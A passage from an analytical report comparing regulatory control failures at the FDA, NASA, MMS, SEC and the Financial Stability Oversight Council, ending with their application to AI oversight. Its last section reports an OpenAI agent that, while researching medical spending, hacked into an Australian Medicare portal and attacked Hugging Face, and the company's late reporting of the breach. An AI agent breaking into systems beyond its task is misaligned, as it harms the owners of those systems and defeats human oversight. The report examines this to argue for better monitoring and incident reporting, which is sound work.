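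Gordon (2018) argues in *"Dynamic Precaution" in Maintaining Financial Stability* that the body monitoring the whole financial system should be outside the existing agencies, because a regulator tends to favor the firms it oversees. He accepts that an outside body will know less about each firm. The council is only partly outside those agencies, since their heads make up most of its voting members.

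### The council's source of data

The Act also created the Office of Financial Research, an office within the Treasury that collects data and does research for the council. It published the paper by Bookstaber and colleagues on feedback loops. According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research*, large banks and any designated nonbank firms fund the office through fees.

One of its recent projects filled a large gap in the data on repos, the short-term secured loans that Bear Stearns came to depend on. Regulators had data on about \$7 trillion of repos, but not on those that two firms arranged directly with each other, without a clearinghouse. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* says that a new data collection covers over \$5 trillion more. By that count, regulators previously had data on less than 60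 percent of the market.

The office reports that in fiscal year 2025 it answered all the council's research requests on time and updated 99 percent of its monitoring tools. These measures track the office's output but don't show whether it noticed any danger early.

### MetLife's designation

MetLife, the largest US life insurer, had about \$900 billion in assets. Under guidance from 2012, the council first screened firms by measures such as size, debt and leverage, and then examined some of them more closely. MetLife reached the final stage of review in July 2013. The council proposed to designate it in September 2014, heard its objections in November, and voted nine to one for designation in December, with the insurance expert voting against.

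The council assumed that MetLife was in serious trouble and worked out what might follow, without claiming that the company was likely to fail. Worried policyholders could cash in their policies and force MetLife to sell assets quickly at low prices. Companies that had lent to MetLife or traded derivatives with it could also lose money.

MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington canceled the designation. She found that the council had not considered how vulnerable the firm was to distress, though it had promised to do so in its guidance. She also found that the council had not shown that the losses would be large enough to do the severe damage described in that guidance, and that it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

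Translated into control terms, Collyer's first two objections were that the council had not followed its own control algorithm. She did not find that MetLife was safe. Her ruling shows how hard it is for a controller to act on a harm that has not happened yet. The council had to defend a chain of hypothetical events, while the costs to MetLife were immediate.

The government appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in October 2016. In January 2018, under a new administration, the council and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal. As a result, no higher court decided whether the council must weigh costs before it designates a firm.

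### What happened to the other designated firms

The council has designated three other nonbank firms, all in 2013, and later released each of them:

| Firm | Designated | Released | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It had sold more than half its assets and relied much less on short-term funding |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | It had become smaller and sold some riskier businesses |
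| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council had reassessed the danger; the firm had not shrunk |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. Its parent, General Electric, had its own business reasons for selling, but it also wanted to escape the extra supervision. MetLife also cited the burden of regulation when it announced in January 2016 that it would separate much of its US retail business. In Prudential's case, the main change was in the council's process model. The council now expected policyholders to withdraw money more slowly than it had assumed, and it gave more weight to state supervision. The correction may have been justified, but no crisis had tested either estimate.

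The Federal Reserve had still not finished its special capital rules for designated insurers when the council released Prudential, the last of them, from designation. The council had taken its strongest control action by designating these insurers, but the Federal Reserve, the controller below it, had not fully carried that action out.

The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO) audits the stability council. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the designation committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any firm to consider. Two other committees continued to look for risks. The member agencies told the auditors that the council could do its job without the designation committee,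 but they were judging a process they run themselves.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

The council has rewritten its approach to designation twice since 2012 and proposed a third change in March 2026. The proposal largely restores the version from President Trump's first term:

| | 2019 | 2023 | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the council starts | With activities across the market | Wherever the risk lies | With activities across the market |
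| Weighs costs and benefits before designating | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assesses how likely the firm is to get into trouble | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

Under an activities-based approach, the council looks for products or practices that could be dangerous, whichever firms are involved. It asks what could set off a loss, how the loss would spread, how it would affect the financial system, and whether it could significantly damage the wider economy. It then works with existing regulators to reduce the risk. The council would consider designating a firm only if this was not enough.

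The 2026 proposal would also let the council notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask it to reply by a deadline with its planned actions. This would give the council better feedback about its own members, but still no power to overrule them. Before designating a firm, the council would also provide an "off-ramp" by identifying steps that the firm or its regulators could take to avoid designation.

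Another change, to the council's goal, would treat obstacles to economic growth, including unduly burdensome regulation, as possible risks to financial stability. Growth helps borrowers repay their debts, but the mortgage boom before 2007 also looked like growth at the time. A council that must look for both too little and too much regulation could face a conflict like the one at the Minerals Management Service.

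Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's staff presented possible revisions in December 2025, according to regreport.info's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). The council voted unanimously for the proposal, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In July 2026 the council was still working on the final version, and it had apparently not issued one by early December.

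### Firms or activities

Bessent said the council should focus on activities "rather than single out individual firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). The proposal's arguments are that existing regulators usually know more about the firms and products, and that extra rules for one firm can give its competitors an unfair advantage. Fire sales are another reason to focus on activities, because a hundred medium-sized funds could together cause one even if none is large enough to designate.

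Gordon replies that the danger depends on how a firm combines activities. Two firms may both borrow through repos, but the one that gets most of its money this way and has little cash is far more likely to suffer a run. He also points out that Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG were all outside traditional commercial banking. Rules for banks can push risky business toward other firms, so he wants a body that can follow it there. He accepts that rules for activities can also help. Before the crisis, the New York Fed pressed derivatives dealers to fix their careless record-keeping, and the back-office breakdown that people had feared did not occur in 2008.

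They also disagree about whether the council should weigh costs and benefits. Suppose that a firm has a chance $p$ of failing each year, that its failure would cost the economy $L$, and that designation would prevent a fraction $r$ of the expected loss. Designation is worth its yearly cost $C$ if

$$p\,r\,L > C.$$

With an invented loss of \$1 trillion and a 20 percent reduction, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a benefit of \$200 million a year. At 1 in 5,000 the benefit would be \$40 million, and at 1 in 200 it would be \$1 billion. Large firms fail too rarely for anyone to estimate $p$ this precisely, so the choice of $p$ could decide the result. Gordon thinks such analysis should play only a limited role because financial stability is the overriding goal. The proposal makes some allowance for the difficulty by letting the council count benefits it cannot quantify and by not requiring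 it to find that the firm is likely to get into trouble.

Supervision can make insurance or credit more expensive, and a council that never had to consider these costs would have little reason to leave a large firm alone. It is harder to decide how much evidence the council should need before acting.

Gordon also favored off-ramps, but he wanted the council to use its designation power to negotiate them. That works only if firms take the threat of designation seriously. *Back to the Future* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, says the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation", which would probably weaken the council's bargaining position. The final stage of MetLife's review had already taken seventeen months. The Act allows the council to waive some steps in an emergency, but by then a firm may have no time to become safer.

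A commentary in *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations* calls the council "inherently a political creature" and favors disbanding it. The council's guidance has changed with the party in power, which supports that description. But this could be as much a reason to end the Treasury Secretary's veto as to abolish the council.

### Three tests after 2010

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to turn assets into cash, and even the market for US government bonds stopped working normally. Nobody could expect the council to predict a pandemic, but its annual report three months earlier had discussed strains in the repo market. The council had also tried to fix one of the weaknesses that the pandemic exposed.

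That weakness was in money market funds, which people and companies use much like bank accounts. The SEC's commissioners could not agree on new rules for these funds in 2012, so the council proposed recommendations to put pressure on them. This helped get the SEC to adopt its own rules in 2014. One rule let some funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. This rule may have worsened the run on funds in March 2020, because it gave investors a reason to leave before their fund reached the threshold. In 2023, the SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions.

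The Federal Reserve calmed the markets by buying more than \$1 trillion of government bonds in about a month and supporting the money market funds, neither of which the council could do.

A year later, Archegos, a family office that invested one family's fortune, collapsed after borrowing heavily to bet on a few stocks. Its banks lost more than \$10 billion. Each bank knew about its own dealings with Archegos but not how much it had borrowed elsewhere. Regulators couldn't add up the positions either, because family offices did not have to file the reports that hedge funds do, and the SEC's reporting rules for the swaps involved took effect only that November. The council therefore lacked feedback, but the losses did not spread far, so even with full information it might reasonably have decided not to designate Archegos.

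Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, is a different kind of test because the Federal Reserve already supervised it. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Ten days before it failed, the FDIC published an estimate that US banks had about \$620 billion of such unrealized losses. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had 31 open findings about the bank's problems but had been too slow to make it fix them. Supporters of designation have to account for this, because designation puts a firm under Federal Reserve supervision.

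After the failure, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary agreed to protect all the bank's depositors. All three have seats on the council, but they used their own legal powers and did not need its vote. The council's regular meetings may have made it easier for them to cooperate, but it is hard to say how much, since they could have called one another without a council.

Castellano, in *Don't Call It a Failure*, doubts that better supervision of particular weaknesses can be enough. He argues that systemic risk emerges from the same interactions that make finance work, and that laws shape these interactions, so regulators are part of the system they try to stabilize. The money market fund rule is an example. He would manage financial crises more like natural disasters, assigning responsibilities for prevention, preparation, emergency response and recovery in advance. The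 council can warn of a crisis but has to leave most of the response to others. His approach would address that gap, though it would not settle who should restrain a dangerous firm before a crisis begins.

### Fewer researchers and a new interest in AI

The research office has become much smaller since 2025. It had 196 employees at the start of President Trump's second term and about 100 by March 2026, when it was planning layoffs to reach 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Its budget documents show spending falling from \$100.5 million in fiscal year 2025 to an estimated \$62 million in 2027, and its data center shrinking from 29 full-time positions to 10. The office has also shut down a platform on which all the council's agencies were meant to analyze data together.

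Republicans in Congress, who tried to eliminate the office in 2025, say that it duplicates other agencies' work and that the council can do its own research. Some duplication is plausible, since the Federal Reserve employs many economists. But the Treasury Department expects the council to have only about 30 staff. The cuts also don't reduce the federal deficit, because fees on financial firms pay for the office.

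The office also laid off 40 people in 2018 under a plan to cut its budget by a quarter, as Competition Policy International's *US Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog* reported, and it rebuilt its staff under the next administration. Feldberg, in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, objects to cutting the office while financial innovation is speeding up. The office did keep its new repo data, which may be more useful to the council than many research papers if enough people remain to study it.

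The council has also changed which risks it looks for. In September 2025 it voted to end its two committees on climate risk. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, criticized the decision in *Trump's Treasury Secretary Abandons Climate Risk Oversight at Great Cost to Americans* (2025). The council now has working groups on market resilience, household finances and artificial intelligence. At its March 2026 meeting, it heard about the effects of growing investment in AI and about private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026).

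The council first named AI as a possible source of financial risk in its 2023 annual report. The Treasury Department's summary of the July 2026 meeting describes four roundtables with industry on AI and a staff presentation that covered cybersecurity and AI's effects on labor and capital markets. The council met in closed session, and the summary gives no findings or recommendations on AI. In September, staff told the council that the financial system as a whole remained resilient, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

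## How well these analyses are supported, and what they find in common

The evidence is better for the FDA, NASA, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and the SEC than for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, because investigators examined each of those four agencies after a disaster. The council has not faced a crisis like that of 2008, so it is hard to tell which of its weaknesses matter most.

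### Seven flaws in four cases

The labels in the table show who identified each flaw. "STAMP" means a study by Leveson, her students or her colleagues, and "inquiry" means an investigation or audit by or for a government body. "Inferred" means the facts are on record, but no STAMP study or inquiry described them as the flaw listed.

| Flaw | FDA and Vioxx | NASA and Columbia | MMS and Deepwater Horizon | SEC and Bear Stearns |
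|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authority or rule | Surveillance office could only advise (STAMP) | Headquarters safety office lacked direct authority (inquiry) | No rule required a negative-pressure test (inquiry) | Banks joined the supervision program voluntarily (inquiry) |
| Late or filtered feedback | News of side effects reached doctors slowly (STAMP) | A shortened briefing left out the engineers' uncertainty (inquiry) | Operators did not have to say when they would test blowout preventers (inquiry) | Lenders revealed their doubts by withdrawing money (STAMP) |
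| Wrong process model | Officials apparently thought the new label was enough (inferred) | Managers saw foam as a maintenance matter (STAMP, inquiry) | MMS trusted blowout preventers despite a consultant's doubts (inferred) | Liquidity test assumed that secured lenders would stay (inquiry) |
| Dependence on the regulated party | Industry fees paid for drug reviews (STAMP, inquiry) | Programs paid for their own safety checks (inquiry) | Industry standards became federal rules (inquiry) | Regulators relied on ratings that issuers paid for (STAMP) |
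| Conflicting goals | The office that approved drugs also decided whether to seek recalls (STAMP) | The launch schedule competed with safety (STAMP, inquiry) | One agency handled both revenue and safety (inquiry) | Housing policy encouraged loans that weakened banks (inferred) |
| Uncoordinated controllers | Surveillance staff did not know about the APPROVe trial (inferred) | Two offices classified the same foam loss differently (inquiry) | An operator took its request to a second district office (inquiry) | SEC's test relied on Federal Reserve loans that nobody had promised (inquiry) |
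| Decay over time | Monitoring lost out as fee-funded reviews grew (inquiry) | NASA cut the safety staff it had added after Challenger (STAMP, inquiry) | The budget reached its low point as deepwater drilling expanded (inquiry) | Regulators let the separation between kinds of bank erode (STAMP) |

Official inquiries alone support 14 of the 28 entries, STAMP studies alone support 6, and both support 4. Even those 4 do not have two independent sources, because the STAMP studies took most of their facts from inquiries and hearings.

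The table has no empty cells partly because its categories are broad. "Conflicting goals" covers both an agency that sells leases and inspects rigs and an office that may not want to admit it approved a dangerous drug. Most large agencies would probably have an entry in every row.

The cases differ in which flaw did the most damage, so a remedy that suits one agency may do little for another. The FDA had the VIGOR results for 22 months before the Vioxx label changed, so acting faster would have helped more than extra feedback. NASA's managers refused feedback they could have had. MMS engineers had few rules to apply to a deepwater well, and the SEC needed to act while Bear Stearns could still borrow.

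### A comparison of twelve disasters

*TeCSMART* (Venkatasubramanian and Zhang, 2016) compares a larger set of disasters without using STAMP. Its framework describes society as seven layers: equipment, plant, management, market, regulators, government and the public. Each layer is a control loop with a sensor, controller, actuator, process and the connections between them. The loops get slower toward the top, from seconds for equipment to years for regulators.

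Each part of a control loop can fail in a few standard ways. A temperature sensor can read too high, too low or not at all. A plant engineer who forecasts production also counts as a sensor in this framework, and the forecast can be too optimistic, too cautious or missing.

Zhang (2018), in *Modeling and Analyzing Systemic Risk in Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, describes how they used the framework to code more than 700 failures from official reports:

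1. Assign each failure to one of five classes (monitoring, decision making, action, communication or structure) and one of 19 subclasses.
2. Identify the layer and the part of the control loop that failed.
3. Compare the disasters to find the failures they share.

The power company FirstEnergy failed to trim trees near its lines before the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. Zhang coded this failure as a late response by an actuator in the plant layer.

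The text refers to twelve disasters, from the Bhopal gas release in 1984 to India's blackouts in 2012, and an appendix adds a mine collapse. Zhang discusses three in detail: the 2003 blackout, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and the financial crisis. All three involved poor training in the bottom three layers and monitoring failures by management. Decision-making failures appeared in almost every layer.

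Regulators also contributed to all three. The federal workplace safety agency had not comprehensively inspected any of the refinery's 29 process units. The Federal Reserve did not start routinely examining banks' subprime lending subsidiaries until a pilot program in July 2007. The power industry's self-regulator knew about FirstEnergy's potential problems but did not make the company change anything. According to Zhang, the other disasters show similar patterns.

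This agreement with Leveson's group is only partly independent. Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and the financial crisis are among the twelve disasters, and both groups relied on the same official reports about them. Both groups also started from control theory, and if every category in an analysis is a way for a control loop to fail, the results will all be control failures.

The categories can also make different problems look alike. Zhang's "conflict of interest" category includes both BP's cost cutting at the refinery and, from the blackout, the settings that disconnect a generator from the grid. Those settings have to protect the generator without shutting it down too readily, which is a difficult engineering tradeoff but has little in common with a company saving money on safety. Zhang also describes no check of whether a second person would have sorted the failures in the same way.

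Zhang compared the framework with the US Chemical Safety Board's chart of the causes of the refinery explosion, and found that the chart left out the regulator's failures. The framework makes such failures harder to overlook when drawing a diagram, but in this case investigators had already found them and criticized the regulator in the board's written report.

### What failures alone cannot show

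Leveson's group and Zhang mostly studied disasters, so they cannot say how common the same flaws are where nothing went wrong. That matters for anyone who wants to use the flaws as warnings. The odds of failure for a regulator with a particular flaw are

$$\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{flaw})}{P(\text{no failure}\mid\text{flaw})}=\frac{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{no failure})}\times\frac{P(\text{failure})}{P(\text{no failure})}.$$

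Suppose that 1 percent of regulators have a disaster in a given decade, and that all of them have the flaw. If 80 percent of the other regulators also have it, a regulator with the flaw has about a 1.2 percent chance of disaster, compared with 1 percent for regulators overall. If only 10 percent of the others have it, the chance is about 9 percent. Studies of disasters provide no estimate of how common the flaw is among regulators that didn't have one.

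Ontario, for example, closed its water-testing laboratories and cut its environment ministry's staff. This affected every town in the province, but most had no deadly outbreak. The changes made an outbreak more likely, but the one in Walkerton also required heavy rain, a vulnerable well and a manager who hid bad test results.

These cases cannot support Zhang's conclusion that "self policing does not work" in any industry, because an industry that policed itself successfully would not appear in a sample of disasters. Leveson herself had recommended a form of self-policing in which offshore oil companies inspect one another.

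Comparisons with companies that avoided disaster are also hard to interpret. Zhang cites federal figures for Ohio and Texas from 2008 to 2010, in which BP had 760 "egregious, willful" safety violations, Sunoco and ConocoPhillips had eight each, and Exxon had one. But the 2005 explosion had already given inspectors a reason to look harder at BP.

The best comparisons in the studies of these regulators came from researchers who did not use STAMP. Carpenter compared drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines with other drugs, and Olson compared fast reviews with slow ones. Both studies included drugs that caused no trouble, so the researchers could estimate how much a particular pressure mattered. Leveson and her colleagues could not do this with their system dynamics models of Vioxx because they lacked the data to test the models as a whole.

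A single case can establish how a particular loss happened. For example, we can see without statistics that Walkerton's laboratory sent its warning to the wrong person. It is harder to show that the same flaw would be dangerous elsewhere.

STAMP's general claim is also hard to test. STAMP defines an accident as the result of inadequate control, so an analyst who knows a loss occurred can always find some control that was inadequate. But more specific claims can be wrong, such as the claim that automatic monitors would have prevented the Walkerton deaths.

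### Whether analysts agree

If the method is reliable, two people who analyze the same accident should reach similar results. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing STAMP with AcciMap, a diagram that Jens Rasmussen developed. AcciMap arranges an accident's causes by level, from government down to physical events, and connects them with arrows.

One test used the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol on 16 April 2014. *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea* (Kwon, 2015), a thesis that Leveson supervised, reports that 172 of the 476 people aboard were rescued. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two STAMP analyses of the sinking with two that used AcciMap. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65 percent, while those in the two AcciMap analyses overlapped by 38 percent. The STAMP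 analyses also made recommendations for a wider range of levels.

The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent. The choice of method may therefore affect the list of causes even more than the choice of investigator does. Some of the difference, however, could come from describing the same cause in different terms. With only two analyses per method, one unusually thorough or careless analyst could have changed the results considerably.

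A larger experiment, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), asked thirty safety practitioners to use CAST, AcciMap and a newer method, AcciNet, to analyze a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They spent an hour on each method and repeated the exercise four weeks later. The researchers compared each participant's two attempts, and compared ten of the participants with one another.

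Agreement was only weak to moderate for all three methods. People using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than people using the other two methods, but they were no better at repeating their own earlier results. Participants did not need previous experience. They learned the methods on the day and had half an hour to practice each one, so experienced analysts might agree more.

The experiment also left out much of the hardest work, because participants classified contributing factors instead of finding them. The researchers gave them a finished control structure and a list of 17 factors for CAST, and a list of 37 factors for AcciMap. The shorter list may have made it easier to agree when using CAST.

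*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes two earlier studies. In 2021 Hulme and colleagues compared practitioners' results with those of experts and again found weak to moderate agreement for all three methods, below the correlation of 0.8 they considered acceptable. In 2022 Igene, Johnson and Long had three teams analyze a health care case using AcciMap, and the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes. The teams agreed less about organizational causes than about those close to the physical events, which is a bad sign for studies of regulators, even if CAST's more detailed instructions help.

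Harrington warns that STPA analysts who know little about human factors, the study of how people work with technology, may miss important hazards. Her thesis gives them templates for thinking through how managers and officials might make unsafe decisions.

None of these experiments asked separate teams to draw the control structure of an agency such as the FDA from scratch. The nearest equivalent is the match between the lists of risks for the technical authority that NASA and Leveson's MIT group made separately, but the report of that match comes from Leveson's group.

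### Regulatory capture

Economists have a simpler explanation for weak oversight. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In this theory, known as regulatory capture, an agency that fails to restrain companies may be doing what its most powerful supporters want.

Regulatory capture explains some of MMS's record well. Oil companies helped to write its standards, and MMS went almost twenty years without requiring a safety management program. It explains Walkerton poorly, since a small public utility had little power over the province. It also doesn't explain why two SEC offices each thought the other would follow up on the findings about Bear Stearns.

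Looking at whom an agency's mistakes helped is one way to distinguish capture from other control failures. A captured agency should mostly err in the industry's favor. MMS let operators test blowout preventers less often, which saved them money, but it also had a permit backlog that could delay their rigs. An agency that served only the oil companies would have hired more people to process permits. MMS therefore seems to have been both too close to the industry and understaffed.

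The system-theoretic and political approaches are compatible. Leveson and her colleagues included industry fees and lobbying in their models of the FDA, but explaining why Congress leaves these pressures in place requires political analysis.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or immediately understands. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others.

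Perrow thought that backup devices often made matters worse by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, which caused part of the core to melt. If he is right, even an excellent regulator cannot make some technologies safe enough, and society should not build the most dangerous ones.

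In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) accept that complexity and coupling increase risk but reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They point out that Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category and manufacturing in a safer one, although airliners rarely crash, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. They also quote his admission that he may have inferred an industry's complexity partly from how often it had accidents.

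Low accident rates do not refute Perrow entirely, because an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be rare. Leveson and her colleagues make a stronger argument, that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, not to whole industries, and that engineers can often change them. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material instead of adding another backup. Lower leverage has a similar effect in banking.

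Other researchers answered Perrow by studying "high reliability organizations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work with few accidents. They attributed the good records to making safety a high priority, learning constantly, having backup systems, and letting people close to the work make decisions in an emergency.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that high reliability organizations had easier problems than NASA. They used well-understood technology, and the aircraft carriers observed in peacetime could delay flights in bad conditions. NASA had to launch shuttles with many technical questions unresolved while Congress and the White House pressed it for results. Telling such an agency to put safety first does not help it decide how much risk to accept.

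Their other objection is that reliability and safety are different, because people can do their jobs reliably and still cause an accident if their decisions conflict. Before the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the schedule did not know how their decisions affected one another, and local freedom to act would not have solved that problem.

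Leveson's group also has trouble classifying systems. The 2009 paper says that spacecraft designers use loosely coupled designs, while the 2011 paper places the shuttle at the opposite extreme from the simple, loosely coupled systems in the high-reliability studies. The shuttle may have been unusual among spacecraft, but neither paper measures coupling in a way that would show whether it was.

Dulac and colleagues say that applying their approach to NASA, the drug industry and a hospital demonstrated that it is practical. These applications show that people can use STAMP, but they do not show that it predicts accidents better than the other theories. Perrow wrote that a proper test of his own scheme would need stricter definitions and systems he had not already examined. STAMP needs the same kind of test, covering both safe and failed organizations, with analysts who do not know which are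 which.

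## Which of these control flaws appear in the oversight of AI

Governments have only recently begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI models, so there is much less evidence about AI oversight than about the FDA or NASA. Some of the flaws from the earlier cases are easy to find in AI oversight, but each did serious damage only under certain conditions. For example, industry fees weakened drug monitoring largely because the law restricted how the FDA could spend them. An analyst who applies these cases to AI has to check whether the same conditions hold.

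| Jurisdiction | Main requirements for developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| European Union | Have outside experts test very capable models; monitor models on the market; report serious incidents | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| New York | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases; summarize the risks of internal use every quarter | January 2027 |
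| Illinois | Similar to California, plus annual independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US federal government | Voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 |
| Australia | Planned: report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation | Bill due in 2027 |

According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, members of Congress have proposed mandatory audits and evaluations before release, but none of these bills has become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws mainly give governments more feedback. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies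 check their claims.

New York's penalties are modest. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for a first violation. The law defines large developers as those with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than a day's revenue for any of them. The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers.

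### When only the company knows

Late feedback was dangerous at Walkerton because the regulated party learned of the problem first and could decide whether to tell anyone else. AI developers can be in the same position when their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) do something dangerous.

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages:

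| Event (Australian time) | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

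The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian Parliament that companies could choose whether to report such breaches. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. AI oversight therefore meets the condition that made late feedback harmful at Walkerton, although nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to hide the breach.

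A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report 26 days sooner. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have had to report 14 days sooner. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, before OpenAI recorded the breach. It found the breach by searching billions of past agent runs, after its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Finding such breaches sooner would require better internal monitoring.

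OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but the portal stayed online for 88 days with a flaw that somebody else could have used.

The Australian government also lost time because OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. A briefing for the minister called the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute heard about it only after one of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. The agency's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent.

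A legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt reports. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of the breach, although the law gives agencies 30 days to assess a breach.

The European Commission has a different problem. Companies must report serious incidents to its AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, and have done so. But Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Commission therefore sent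 OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe.

Her remark about the companies fits what happened before the Hugging Face attack. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), summarizing a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established, reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. NASA's managers had likewise seen foam strikes without understanding the danger. A regulator that received OpenAI's raw data in May might also have missed the significance, unless it had people who knew what to look for.

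Australia's review of the Medicare breach recommended time limits for reporting and suggested that the government explore protections for companies that report near misses. Such protections could matter because a company may not report if it expects regulators to use the report against it. The government accepted the recommendations, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on how officials could use the reports.

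### Who pays for the checking

Industry money did the most damage when those who paid could influence how much checking took place or who did it. NASA's shuttle program, drug companies and issuers of mortgage securities all had this influence.

Whether the Illinois audits meet this condition will depend on how developers choose and pay their auditors. A developer that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one will have the same kind of influence as an issuer of securities. The state could reduce that influence by assigning auditors itself or by specifying what every audit must cover. The audits start in 2028, so it is too early to tell whether payment affects their results.

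In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators should learn much more than someone who reads only a published report, but the companies offered this access voluntarily and may be able to limit it later. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator must be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when working in its building. They also say that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Better access would not give them the power to do so. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was independent of the shuttle program, but it too could only advise.

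New York has created an evaluation center at a public university, funded with \$55 million in donations and capital. This could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test, if those companies supply little of the money. Donors also have less influence when they give a large sum at the start than when they renegotiate fees every few years, though the center will eventually need more money.

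*Safe before sale*, a 2023 study of the FDA by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended mandatory industry fees to pay for AI oversight. The drug cases do not rule out such fees. Britain's offshore regulator also charges companies, which cannot avoid paying by choosing another regulator. A fee for AI oversight would be safer if the law fixed it for a long period and let the regulator decide how to spend it.

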